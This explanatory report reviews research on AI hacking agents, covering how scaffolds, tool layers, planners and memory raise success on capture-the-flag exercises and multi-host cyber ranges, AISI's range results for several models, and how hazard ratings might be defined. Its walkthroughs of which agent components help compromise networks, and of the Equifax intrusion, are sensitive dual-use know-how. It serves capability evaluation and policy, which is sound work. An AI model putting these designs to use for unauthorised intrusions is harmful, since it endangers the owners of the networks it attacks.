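# How scaffolding and tool access turn AI hacking skills into end-to-end cyber capability

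## What is tested: model, tools, scaffold and multi-host intrusion

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It can describe a cyberattack or write the code for part of one, but it cannot send anything to another computer on its own. For that it needs separate software that runs the commands in the model's output and returns the results. Engineers call this software a scaffold or harness, and they call the model and scaffold together an agent.

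Governments and AI companies test agents on hacking tasks to estimate what an attacker could do with a new model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked these capabilities since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely finish beginner exercises. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

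Most such exercises involve no more than one machine, while an attacker on a company's network usually has to pass through several to reach anything worth stealing. How well skill at the exercises carries over to a network depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a law or company policy that limits dangerous cyber capability has to specify which combination of model and scaffold it measures.

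### The action loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The scaffold executes any requested call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the output contains no tool request.

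The same loop drives a hacking agent, with a network scan in place of the file listing. A person can even take the software's place in the loop. For the paper *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested an older hacking assistant called PentestGPT by typing each command it recommended into the attacking machine by hand.

In Codex, the scaffold resends the whole transcript with every query because the model retains nothing between queries. The model can't access any part of the transcript that the scaffold leaves out. The transcript must also fit within the context window, the largest number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that one query can hold. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls and exhaust this window. Codex therefore compacts the transcript once it passes a threshold, replacing it with a shorter version of what has happened so far.

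### What each part of a scaffold adds

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six jobs: turning raw output into something the model can use, choosing what enters the prompt, running the loop, executing actions, storing results, and checking or constraining what the agent does. Research on hacking agents tends to describe more concrete parts, which don't match these six jobs one to one.

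A tool library is a set of ready-made programs or functions that the model can call. Without one, the model has to write its own network scanner or exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), either of which it could get wrong. Singer and colleagues read the logs of the best earlier system they tested and found that it used incorrect commands in 6% to 41% of its relevant tasks, depending on the model and the network. In one run, the model wrote an elaborate exploit for a famous, well-documented flaw, but the exploit didn't work.

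In the same logs, between 47% and 90% of that system's tasks also failed in a different way: they were irrelevant to the attack, such as guessing passwords on services that offered no way in. A planning layer addresses this by separating the choice of the next goal from its execution. In Incalmo, which Singer and colleagues built around such a layer, the model outputs a goal, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and other software translates it into commands.

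Another component is memory of the network's state, a record kept outside the transcript of which machines the agent has found, what runs on them and which passwords it holds. One run in the logs reached 54,000 tokens after 108 commands, and a single command had returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. A password found early in such a transcript may become useful only much later, on a different machine, after a lot of irrelevant output. The agent can query a database for the password instead of searching the transcript.

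Each sub-agent does one narrow job and reports back a short result, which keeps the main transcript short. A sub-agent may be another copy of the model, a different model, or an ordinary program with no model inside. Incalmo's standard sub-agents are ordinary programs. Guo and colleagues point out that some harnesses route work among several models, so "the model" can refer to more than one.

The token budget, which is more a setting than a component, caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens on its easier puzzles, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on its simulated networks. A larger budget gives the model more room to explore, discover failures and try other approaches, but it adds no new knowledge.

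Every practical test gives the model some tools or scaffolding, so a "bare" model means one with minimal support. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard agent that AISI ran on a simulated corporate network. The agent alternated between reasoning and action in a loop, used Kali Linux (an operating system for security testing) and additional cyber tools, and compacted long transcripts. This set-up counts as simple, but it already includes a tool library and a crude form of memory.

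The boundary between model and scaffold also moves over time. Guo and colleagues describe developers training planning, tool use and error recovery into the model, so that it can do work that once needed a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Any score for the model alone is therefore inferred from the score of a model with a particular harness.

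### From a puzzle to an intrusion

The most common hacking test is the capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), a self-contained puzzle whose solution is a hidden string called the flag. Many CTFs don't involve a break-in; the task may be to crack a badly designed cipher. Harder ones require a series of steps on one machine. CTFs measure component skill, the ability to do one part of an attack.

A multi-host intrusion must pass through several machines, often on separate network segments, before it reaches its objective. Testers run these intrusions on simulated networks called cyber ranges. An agent has carried out an end-to-end operation if it gets from its starting position to the final objective without a human choosing the steps.

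The usual example of a multi-host intrusion is the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, and Singer and colleagues modelled one of their test networks on it. *Data Protection*, a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, gives the fullest account. In March 2017 a federal security team publicised a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. They confirmed that they could run commands there but took nothing at that point.

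On 13 May attackers entered through the same website and began searching the three databases connected to it. They found a store of personal data that also held unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to get into 48 unrelated databases. They ran about 9,000 queries and were inside for about 76 days. A device meant to inspect the traffic wasn't doing so because a digital certificate had expired ten months before the breach.

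Accounts differ on where the passwords were stored. Singer and colleagues place them on one of the web servers, GAO places them in a data repository reached from the website, and the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) mentions only a file. In all three accounts, the attackers entered through a known flaw and found credentials that gave them access to more machines, which held the valuable data.

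None of this took exceptional technique. The flaw had been public for two months, and the attackers only had to read the passwords. They succeeded by finding the file and recognizing what it gave access to, in a network that nobody had designed as an exercise. A CTF removes most of that work because the solver knows that a flag exists and roughly where to look.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agents could spread after the initial entry in eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, completed 31.7% of these tasks when it received only the address of the entry point, and 46.3% with more concrete hints about the route. *RangeFactory* (2026), which tested agents on cyber ranges generated automatically from single-flaw exercises, reports a substantial gap between early compromise and compromise sustained across several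 machines.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Part of that gap would exist even if every step were easy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest model of it. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any uncorrected error ends the attempt. The agent then completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*, and its success rate falls to a chosen rate *s* or below at ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, rounded up.

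Take 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that AISI uses.

| Success at each step | Success over 32 steps | Chain length at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 69 steps |
| 95%, with one retry per step | 92% | 277 steps |

In the last row, the chance of failing the same step twice is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Each step therefore succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of completing all 32 steps is 0.9975 to the power of 32, or about 92%. Being able to retry individual steps matters a great deal, because if the agent could only restart the whole attack, a second attempt would raise its chance of success from 19% to 35%.

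The table also shows why a modest improvement in a model can look like a sudden jump in capability. If the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, a CTF score would barely change, but the model would go from rarely completing the 32-step chain to usually completing it. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the AISI range in six of ten attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 98.4% per step under this formula.

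That last figure is not very reliable, because real steps differ from one another and are not independent. Even the number of steps depends partly on how they are counted. The Equifax breach can be outlined in three or four steps, but the logs record more than 9,000.

*LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found errors concentrated on a few hard steps. If 30 of the 32 steps always succeed and the other two succeed 20% of the time, the average is still 95%, but the full chain succeeds only 4% of the time. One retry per step raises that to 13%, compared with 92% when all steps are equally difficult. Dependence between steps can instead raise the chain's success rate. If half of all attempts go perfectly and the other half run at 90% per step, the average is again 95%, but the full chain succeeds about 52% of the time. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on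 the chain's success rate.

A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models the trivial task of keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and inserted mistakes into the transcript of earlier turns. The more mistakes they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models showed the same effect, but recent "thinking" models, which work through intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not. Adding numbers is very different from hacking, so the result is better evidence that such an effect exists than of its size in an intrusion.

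The steps of an intrusion also depend on one another in a way that sums do not, because each result can change what the agent is able to attack next. A failed exploit denies the agent one machine and, as Singer and colleagues observe, hides every weakness it would have discovered from that machine. A success can expose many new targets, as when one file of passwords gave access to 48 databases. Defenders may also respond to the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on passive networks and 0–55% of the time once AI defenders were active. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt there used up little besides tokens.

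This is why recovery from errors matters so much, and why the 92% in the table is hard to achieve. A retry helps only if the agent notices the failure, the target is still available, and the second attempt changes whatever made the first one fail. Where those conditions hold, very long chains are possible. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model computing a checksum through 196 dependent steps, with individual operations repeated until they were reliable. Arithmetic is the easiest case for retries because a failed attempt has no side effects, whereas a failed step in an intrusion can lock an account or alert defenders.

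An agent in a network more often has to recover by changing course. When Incalmo attacked its copy of the Equifax network, it broke into a web server that gave it no way further in, then went back and broke into the other one. The scaffold can support such a recovery by recording what remains untried and leaving enough of the token budget for another attempt, but the model has to supply a sensible alternative.

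### Four things a hazard definition could rate

A definition of hazardous cyber capability needs an object to apply to, and there are four candidates.

- The bare model, with a minimal loop that runs its commands and returns the output. Since even this includes some scaffold, a definition would have to fix the loop, the tools and the token budget.
- The product as shipped, meaning the model inside its developer's own scaffold. Liu and colleagues rate pairs of this kind, such as GPT-5.5 with Codex. The product also includes whatever safeguards the developer has put in front of the model: Singer and colleagues could not test several OpenAI models because a safeguard in the public interface stopped them from executing attacks.
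- The best available scaffolded system, which is the model combined with the most effective scaffold that a relevant actor could obtain at a given date. The definition would have to name the actor as well as the date, because a hobbyist and an intelligence service have different scaffolds within reach. Some are within everyone's reach; Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code.
- The best scaffolded system foreseeable during the model's life, including scaffolds that nobody has built yet. A rating of this kind is a forecast. It depends on how long people will go on using the model and on how much scaffolds will improve in the meantime, and Guo and colleagues already describe systems that search for better harness designs automatically.

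## Ablation studies: which parts of a scaffold matter

The differences between these four ratings would depend on how much a scaffold adds to the model inside it. Researchers measure this with an ablation, in which they keep the model fixed, add or remove one part of the scaffold, and compare the scores. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation that separates the effects of tools and planning. (Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.) They first examined why existing agents fail, then built their own agent, PentestGPT v2, based on what they found.

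### Missing means and poor planning

Deng and colleagues ran five existing agents on three sets of targets. The first, XBOW, has 104 web-hacking exercises that typically take one to three steps. The second has 13 deliberately vulnerable practice machines from the Hack The Box and VulnHub collections, and the agent has to take full control of each one. The third, GOAD (Game of Active Directory), is a practice network of five Windows machines, where a successful attack chains five to ten steps across several of them.

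The researchers then read 200 transcripts of failed attempts, 40 from each agent. In 42% of the failures, which the paper calls Type A, the agent described a suitable attack but didn't have the right tool, got the command wrong or misread the output. In the other 58%, called Type B, the agent had already used its tools successfully in the same run but planned poorly. It forgot a password it had found, committed to one route too early, or kept scanning and never attacked.

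Poor planning caused a larger share of failures in longer attacks. On XBOW, 68% of failures occurred because the agent lacked the means to carry out the attack, such as tool documentation, while on GOAD 79% came from poor planning. To check the first category, the researchers gave PentestGPT the documentation it had lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. The planning category rests more on judgement. Two researchers sorted the transcripts by hand, and the researchers' own system is based on their explanation that agents plan poorly because they cannot tell how hard a route will be.

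### Adding the parts one at a time

PentestGPT v2 has three main parts. The tool layer wraps 38 security tools in software that checks the model's inputs before running anything and returns the output in a fixed format. It also includes searchable documentation. The memory is a database of machines, passwords and open connections. The scaffold puts only the relevant entries into each prompt.

The planner keeps a tree of possible routes outside the transcript and scores each one's difficulty. The score is a weighted average of the estimated number of steps remaining (30%), the weakness of the evidence so far (30%), the share of the context window already used (20%) and the failure rate on that route (20%). The agent gathers more information when the score is high, attacks when it is low, and drops the route if the score stays very high after three attempts.

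Deng and colleagues started from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a command line and a simple loop, then added the parts in order.

| Configuration | XBOW exercises solved | Practice machines taken (of 13) | GOAD machines taken (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal loop | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tool layer and planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With tool layer, planner and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

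The tool layer produced the largest gain on the web exercises, 14 points, but no gain on the network. The planner then added 9 points and one GOAD machine, and the memory added 8 points and another machine. These results fit the diagnosis, because a wrong command can cause an agent to fail a three-step exercise, but an agent in a network also has to remember what it has found and decide where to go next.

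Each gain on GOAD, though, is only one machine on one network. Results on the 13 practice machines varied by about one machine between trials, so the tool layer's single extra machine could be noise. The web scores varied by only two or three points, so those gains are more reliable.

The order of the additions matters too. The planner was only tested with the tool layer already in place, so the experiment can't show what the planner would add alone. On the practice machine Falafel, the original PentestGPT extracted scrambled passwords, made 47 failed attempts to crack them and never tried anything else. In PentestGPT v2, the planner detected the failures and switched to other ways past the login, and the documentation search then found a known weakness that worked. The agent needed both parts to get in, but in a cumulative table the whole gain would appear under whichever part was added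 second.

The planner can also give up too soon. PlayerTwo was the only practice machine that the full system never compromised, and getting in required exploiting a custom protocol with no public documentation. The planner dropped this route after three failures because its score cannot distinguish a dead end from a problem that needs a new idea. On the last GOAD machine, the agent identified the right attack but failed because it reached its token limit.

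### What happened to the older scaffolds

A second comparison in the same paper may matter more for rating models. With GPT-5.2, four older purpose-built agents solved 50–61% of the XBOW exercises and compromised seven to nine practice machines and one or two GOAD machines. The minimal loop solved 54% of the exercises and compromised eight practice machines and two GOAD machines. For this model, then, about two years of scaffold design added almost nothing to what a command line and a simple loop already provided.

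Deng and colleagues argue that the older designs compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Summaries, for instance, helped models with short context windows, and separate agents helped models that followed long instructions badly. They cite a narrowing gap between agents as evidence. The five agents scored between 27% and 39% on XBOW with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5.

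That narrowing is modest, from 12 points to 9. The paper reports a similar trend on the practice machines, where the spread fell from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, an agent specialised for Windows networks. Cochise took four machines with either model, while the best of the other agents rose from six to eight, so the spread across all five agents grew from two to four. The minimal loop's score supports the argument better than the convergence does.

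### Error correction and memory

Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) ran a similar ablation in *APT-Agent*, with a weaker model and an easier target. Their agent used GPT-4o to attack Metasploitable 2, a training virtual machine full of known flaws. It had to steal a file through each of seven vulnerable services, with ten attempts per service.

The agent relies on a library of ready-made exploits, and the model has to give their names exactly. GPT-4o often made up plausible names, so the scaffold's error-correction component compares each name with a list of 3,253 real ones and substitutes the closest match. The memory component is a short log of every command and whether it worked, which the scaffold adds to the next prompt.

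| Configuration | Successes in 70 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 59 | 84.3% |
| No error correction | 50 | 71.4% |
| No memory | 46 | 65.7% |
| Neither part | 38 | 54.3% |

Removing error correction reduced the number of successes by 9, removing memory reduced it by 13, and removing both reduced it by 21. The combined loss is nearly the sum of the separate losses, which suggests that the two parts fix different failures. In the ablation runs, the model invented 16 of 53 exploit names, and the correction software recovered 10 of them. The memory mainly stopped the agent from repeating commands that had already failed. A drop of 9 successes in 70 is close to what chance could produce, so the effect of error correction is less certain than the effect of memory.

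The form of the memory also mattered. In a smaller test with five runs for each form, the agent succeeded five times with the short log, twice with the full conversation, and once with running summaries.

Li and colleagues conclude that reliability depends less on model scale than on safeguards of this kind. Their own tests give some reason to doubt this, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama model did not achieve a single successful exploit in the same set-up. The scaffold improved a model that could already succeed half the time, but it could not make up for the component skills that the other two lacked.

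The test conditions also made attacks easier. When an attack required guessing a password, the researchers supplied a short list that contained the right one. Metasploitable 2 is so widely used that GPT-4o may well have seen solutions to it in training. Memorised solutions would help all four configurations, so the differences between them might remain on an unfamiliar target. But correcting an agent's exploit names helps little if the agent doesn't already know the flaw.

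### Replacing the planner

Two other groups tried to improve planning by replacing the planner. In *Pen-Strategist*, Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen-3-14B, on strategic decisions from 240 practice machines. They then replaced GPT-5 with it as the planner in three older scaffolds. On six machines outside the training data, the agents completed between 43% and 53% more subtasks than with GPT-5.

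The planner's model changed while the scaffold stayed the same, so this is not a pure ablation. The result shows that training can supply some of the planning skill that other researchers build into scaffold software. A rating of the model as released could therefore go out of date even if nobody writes a better scaffold.

A smaller test by Ginige and colleagues did add a scaffold part, a classifier that picks the next action and limits the agent to installed tools. On three machines, one of the older agents completed 49% of subtasks on average. The trained planner raised this to 60%, and adding the classifier raised it to 66%. The machines had only 19 subtasks in total, so these gains amount to about two subtasks from the planner and about one from the classifier. The classifier eliminated errors from unavailable tools, but the agent then ran into the next obstacle, and failures to write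 a working exploit rose from one to three.

In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) moved part of the planning out of the language model and into a classical planner, an ordinary program that stores the facts each action requires and produces. From what the agent knows so far, the planner can work out every action that is currently possible. In their system, CheckMate, the model picks one of the possible actions and carries it out, and a language model or a set of fixed rules translates the result into new facts for the planner.

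Wang and colleagues compared CheckMate with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 120 vulnerable applications. CheckMate gained interactive access in 88% of its attempts, and they report that it improved success rates by more than 20%. On 20 tasks that both agents could complete, CheckMate cost 53% less and took 54% less time. When the researchers repeated tasks three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of them.

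It is unclear how much of this comes from the planner, because CheckMate also includes a library of predefined actions for specialised tools. Wang and colleagues did compare it with versions of Claude Code that had searchable tool documentation or a structured plan file. All the set-ups gained remote access, and the reported differences were in cost, time and consistency. This is good evidence that a planner makes a capable agent cheaper and more consistent, but weaker evidence that it lets the agent do something new.

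Their most striking result came from swapping whole components. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had beaten every earlier system they tested. When they kept Sonnet 4.5 but replaced Claude Code with another general agent, Open Interpreter, the combination never confirmed an exploitable flaw. Neither did Claude Code when they replaced Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. An evaluator who had tested Sonnet 4.5 only in Open Interpreter would have badly underrated it, even though neither scaffold was designed for hacking.

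### Teams of agents and bigger toolkits

These researchers all tested systems they had built themselves, often against rivals with default settings. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 13 open-source hacking scaffolds on a single model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. For reference, it also included two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with a simple prompt and basic tools. Each system attempted 22 XBOW exercises twice. Harder exercises earned more points, and the maximum total score was 130.

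With the model held fixed, the best hacking scaffold scored 88 and the worst, an automated version of PentestGPT, scored 18. The two general agents scored 72 and 69, ahead of nine of the 13 purpose-built systems. The best scaffold beat the stronger general agent by 16 points, while the worst fell 54 points below it, so much of the difference between scaffolds came from ones that hurt the model's performance.

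Dividing the work among a team of agents brought no consistent benefit. Three single-agent designs finished in the top six, and several teams did worse because they handled memory badly as information passed between agents. On the hard exercises, though, most teams used fewer tokens per call because each agent saw only its own part of the work.

Peng and colleagues also removed the searchable knowledge bases from six scaffolds. Three of the scaffolds improved significantly, one of them from 42 points to 57. In the logs, the retrieved notes often didn't match the target and led the agent to look for the wrong flaw. In another test, giving a scaffold fewer tools left its score about the same.

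Reliable use of a few tools appears to help more than access to many. This result and the 14 points that PentestGPT v2 gained from its tool layer seem to conflict because the two experiments changed different things. Peng and colleagues varied the number of tools, while the tool layer in PentestGPT v2 also made the model's use of them more reliable by checking inputs and tidying outputs. The APT-Agent results are consistent with this explanation. In a separate test on 78 made-up exploit names, searching a database for related text corrected 5% of them, while matching the spelling against real names corrected 52%.

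Each XBOW exercise has a single web target, however, and the agents in the APT-Agent, Pen-Strategist and CheckMate tests also attacked one machine or application at a time. The tool layer's gain on XBOW disappeared on GOAD, so these other gains may not carry over to a network either. In these studies, the only evidence on which parts matter in a multi-host intrusion is the two extra GOAD machines that PentestGPT v2 took with its planner and memory.

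### Simpler scaffolds, stronger models

GOAD is also where the case for simple scaffolds looks strongest. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) describe a new version of the agent that Deng and colleagues had tested. Its core is 630 lines of code, compared with about 4,900 for Incalmo. They write that the field's complex early scaffolds gave way to simpler ones as models became more capable, and ask whether purpose-built hacking scaffolds are a temporary response to weak models.

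Happe and Cito ran Cochise on GOAD five times with each of two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, starting from a machine already inside the network. GOAD's machines belong to three domains, groups of computers and accounts under common administration. Every run captured at least one domain, and three of the five runs with each model captured all three. In the earlier tests by Deng and colleagues, Cochise with GPT-5 took two of five machines. Happe and Cito attribute the offensive capability to the models rather than to their own code.

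This is compatible with the gains from planning in PentestGPT v2, because Cochise is simple only in that it is short. It has a planner that maintains a written tree of tasks, a store of findings and captured accounts, and a fresh sub-agent for each task. These are basic versions of the planner and memory that helped PentestGPT v2 compromise more GOAD machines in the ablation. Cochise lacks PentestGPT v2's difficulty scores and its elaborate tool layer, which had added nothing on GOAD.

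Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent with no way to manage a long attack. In pilot runs it broke into GOAD but never achieved a multi-stage compromise. They caution that they tried only one such scaffold, with one model, at one point in time. They also didn't test Cochise without its planner, so we can't tell from their work how much the planner contributes with a model as strong as Opus 4.7.

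The papers disagree mainly over how elaborate the planning has to be. PentestGPT v2 took three GOAD machines with Gemini 3 Pro and four with Claude Opus 4.5, but never the root domain's controller. Cochise captured all three domains, which should include that controller, using Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 3 Pro. This is only weak evidence for Cochise's simpler scaffold, because one paper counts machines and the other counts domains, and the two agents may not have had the same starting position or budget. GOAD is also public, so any of these models may have been trained on accounts of how to attack it.

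The two papers also disagree about whether planning aids will keep their value as models improve. Deng and colleagues expect them to, although they accept that future models may solve problems they now class as hard. Happe and Cito think models may absorb most of the planning, but they expect scaffolds to keep helping smaller models. The ablations so far suggest that a scaffold helps most when a model can carry out the individual steps but can't yet organise them. In the APT-Agent tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't yet carry out the steps. GPT-5.2 could, but it still needed help organising them, since the full PentestGPT v2 scaffold raised its XBOW score by 31 points and doubled the number of GOAD machines it compromised.

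## Repeated range tests: simple scaffolds and stronger models

Testers can also keep a simple scaffold fixed and run stronger models in it, the reverse of an ablation. Cyber ranges suit this because testers can rebuild the same network for every new model. If a new model in the simple scaffold completes an attack that an older model needed an elaborate scaffold to complete, elaborate scaffolding matters less than it did, at least on that network.

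### Two Claude models on the Equifax network

Anthropic made a small comparison of this kind on a copy of the Equifax network. It tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 with only a command-line shell and the standard tools in Kali Linux, and also with Incalmo, the planning layer that Singer and colleagues built. It tested the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only the shell and standard tools.

| Model | Shell and standard tools | Incalmo |
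|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | Never found the target machines | Copied data from all 48 databases |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Succeeded in 2 of 5 trials | Not part of the comparison |

With the shell, Sonnet 3.5 searched the files on its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and ended the attempt without scanning the target network. Incalmo did most of the technical work for the model. One action scanned the network and identified its services, and another broke into a web server, with the toolkit identifying the flaw and supplying the exploit. The model then found 48 sets of database credentials and used them all.

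Sonnet 4.5 did the technical work itself. It scanned the network in about two minutes, recognised the web application, recalled the Apache Struts flaw without looking it up, and wrote a working exploit. It then found login keys on the web server and used that server to reach databases it couldn't contact directly.

Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning for the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. The shell test is weak evidence about its knowledge, because Sonnet 3.5 stopped before it needed to know anything about Struts. The Incalmo test is weak evidence of strategic reasoning, since Incalmo's short list of actions includes scanning and may have supplied the first step of the plan as well as the means of carrying it out.

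Sonnet 4.5's two successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. The published excerpts show it taking data from at least two databases, which is less than Sonnet 3.5 took with Incalmo. The Struts flaw is also well documented, and the network had no active defences. The stronger model had replaced much of the scaffold on this one network, but it still couldn't make meaningful progress without Incalmo on five of the nine ranges that Anthropic tested.

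### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has tested many more models on a single network, called The Last Ones. It simulates a company with about 20 machines on four subnets, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts without any passwords and has to find flaws, steal credentials and move between machines until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that this 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so neither tests the initial break-in.

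*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports figures from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-security authority, on how AI models performed in a simulated enterprise attack. By March 2026, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack in eighteen months. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, but no public model had completed the whole attack.

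Performance fell sharply in phases that required reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and in operations that required managing several processes at once. A better scaffold could plausibly help manage the processes, since ordinary software can track parallel work, but it couldn't easily make up for a lack of skill at reverse engineering.

In April 2026, AISI reported the first complete attacks on The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

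OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has two published scores on The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, AISI's first report on the model, which Digital Today dates to 30 April, gave 2 completions in 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 in 10 without explaining the change. AISI may have run the test again or rescored the earlier attempts, but the difference is too small to matter. A model that finishes a quarter of the time would score 2 out of 10 in 28% of ten-attempt tests and 3 out of 10 in 25%.

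Mythos Preview's score rose after AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The rise on The Last Ones would not be convincing alone, because two equally good models would differ by at least three successes in ten about a quarter of the time, but the Cooling Tower completions make a real improvement more likely. Both checkpoints have the same public name, so a hazard rating for "Mythos Preview" would have to specify which one it covers.

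Cooling Tower also shows that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. If all steps on a range were equally hard, the newer checkpoint's results would correspond to a success rate of about 98% per step on The Last Ones and only 84% on Cooling Tower. Cooling Tower has fewer steps but was harder because each step was harder, or at least because its designers divided the attack into larger steps.

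### An open-weight model on the same network

In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented as an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot control which scaffold people use with it, so a rating based on the developer's own product would have little meaning.

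According to Woodward and Rogoyski, in a 32-step corporate network test whose description matches The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged step 17 and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged step 28.5, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

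The following table collects the results on The Last Ones, including this one.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | About 22 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
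| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July | Leading American models | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's average is close to what Opus 4.6 averaged a few months earlier. This fits an estimate by the NCSC's Peter Haigh, based on AISI's work, that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. In 2025, AISI estimated the lag at six to ten months.

The same assessment included ExploitBench, 41 tasks that each require the model to develop an exploit for a recent flaw in V8, the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, whereas the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. A model can therefore complete The Last Ones, at least occasionally, without being able to write the hardest kinds of exploit, because combining known techniques is enough on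 a weakly defended network.

The averages also suggest that the hardest steps come late in the chain. If every step were equally hard, Mythos Preview, which finished 3 times in 10, would have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. Kimi K3, which finished once in 10, would have completed about 12, but it reached step 17. The samples are small, but if this is right, a scaffold that helped with only a few late steps could greatly increase the number of complete attacks while barely changing the average.

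### How constant is the simple scaffold?

AISI's standard agent on this network is the simple one described earlier, but token budgets and the number of attempts have varied more. In the April comparison, AISI gave recent models up to 100 million tokens per attempt but stopped Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o at 10 million. It ran the newest models ten times at the full budget and several older ones only five times. Some of the gap between old and new models could come from the difference in token budgets, although the progress of all the models can still be compared at 10 million tokens.

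AISI compares models' component skills more strictly, using a suite of self-contained exercises with a simple scaffold and a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. It summarises the results as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

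These estimates are uncertain because only six exercises take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed human attempts at them. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also says that its simple scaffold and token limit understate what the models can do. The series is therefore useful for tracking improvement in models, but its absolute horizons are too low to show what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

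Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest exercises on every attempt. It completed The Last Ones, a network attack, in at most 6 of 10 attempts, even with a token budget 40 times as large. The comparison is imperfect because the network attack takes a human longer than any of the exercises. Still, it suggests that a model that passes nearly every test of component skills can often fail to combine them in an end-to-end operation.

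### Zero Energy

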